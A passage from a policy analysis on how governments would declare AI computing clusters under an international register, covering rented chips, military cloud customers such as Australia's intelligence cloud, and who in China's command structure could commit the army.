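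Declarations could easily omit rented chips or count them twice. Suppose a company owns 30,000 H100-equivalents and a ministry rents 10,000 of them. A rival adding up the entries would count 40,000 if both reported the rented chips, and 20,000 if each left them for the other to report. A contract may also let the ministry take over more chips in an emergency, in which case an entry listing only its ordinary use would understate how many it could use in a war.

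The company that hosts the cluster may welcome a rule that puts every competitor on the register, but it will not want to advertise a military customer after Iran said it attacked Amazon's data centers because Amazon supported American forces. It may also worry that foreign customers will leave if they learn they share a building with an intelligence agency.

Some arrangements involve a third government. In 2024 Australia announced a deal worth at least A$2 billion for Amazon to build a top secret cloud for its intelligence agencies and armed forces, in three data centers at undisclosed sites in Australia. Under the MIRI draft, Australia would have to declare these sites because they are on its territory. It would have to get much of the information from Amazon, an American company, and the register would then go to Washington and Beijing.

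A workable rule would require the owner of the chips to report the count and the agency to report its share, both to a single office with the security clearances to compare them. Governments could set up this office before any agreement exists, since they need the same information to know how much computing power their own forces could use.

### China's armed forces

China's People's Liberation Army has published no known position on declaring AI clusters, and outsiders cannot say which of its organisations owns the largest ones. In April 2024 China broke up the force that had handled military space, cyber and network operations and created three new ones, so even well-informed accounts from before then could be out of date. Public tenders show some of the AI systems that Chinese units buy, but outsiders cannot tell from them how officers would argue over a register of clusters.

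Formally, China's army answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The Ministry of National Defense deals mainly with foreign militaries and does not command troops, so its agreement to a register would not be enough to commit the army. The Foreign Ministry has no authority over the army either.

There are occasional hints that China's civilian leaders do not know everything the army does. In January 2011 the army flew its new J-20 stealth fighter for the first time while the American defense secretary, Robert Gates, was in Beijing. American officials said that when Gates asked about the flight, President Hu Jintao and the civilians with him seemed unaware of it. But Hu may have been pretending, or may have known about the program but not that morning's test. He also had less control over the army than Xi is generally thought to have.

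American and Soviet experience is not enough to predict what Chinese planners would prefer. They might want data on American clusters as much as American commanders wanted data on Russian missiles, or they might value their own secrecy more. Xi could in principle overrule them, but nobody outside his circle knows what advice he gets.
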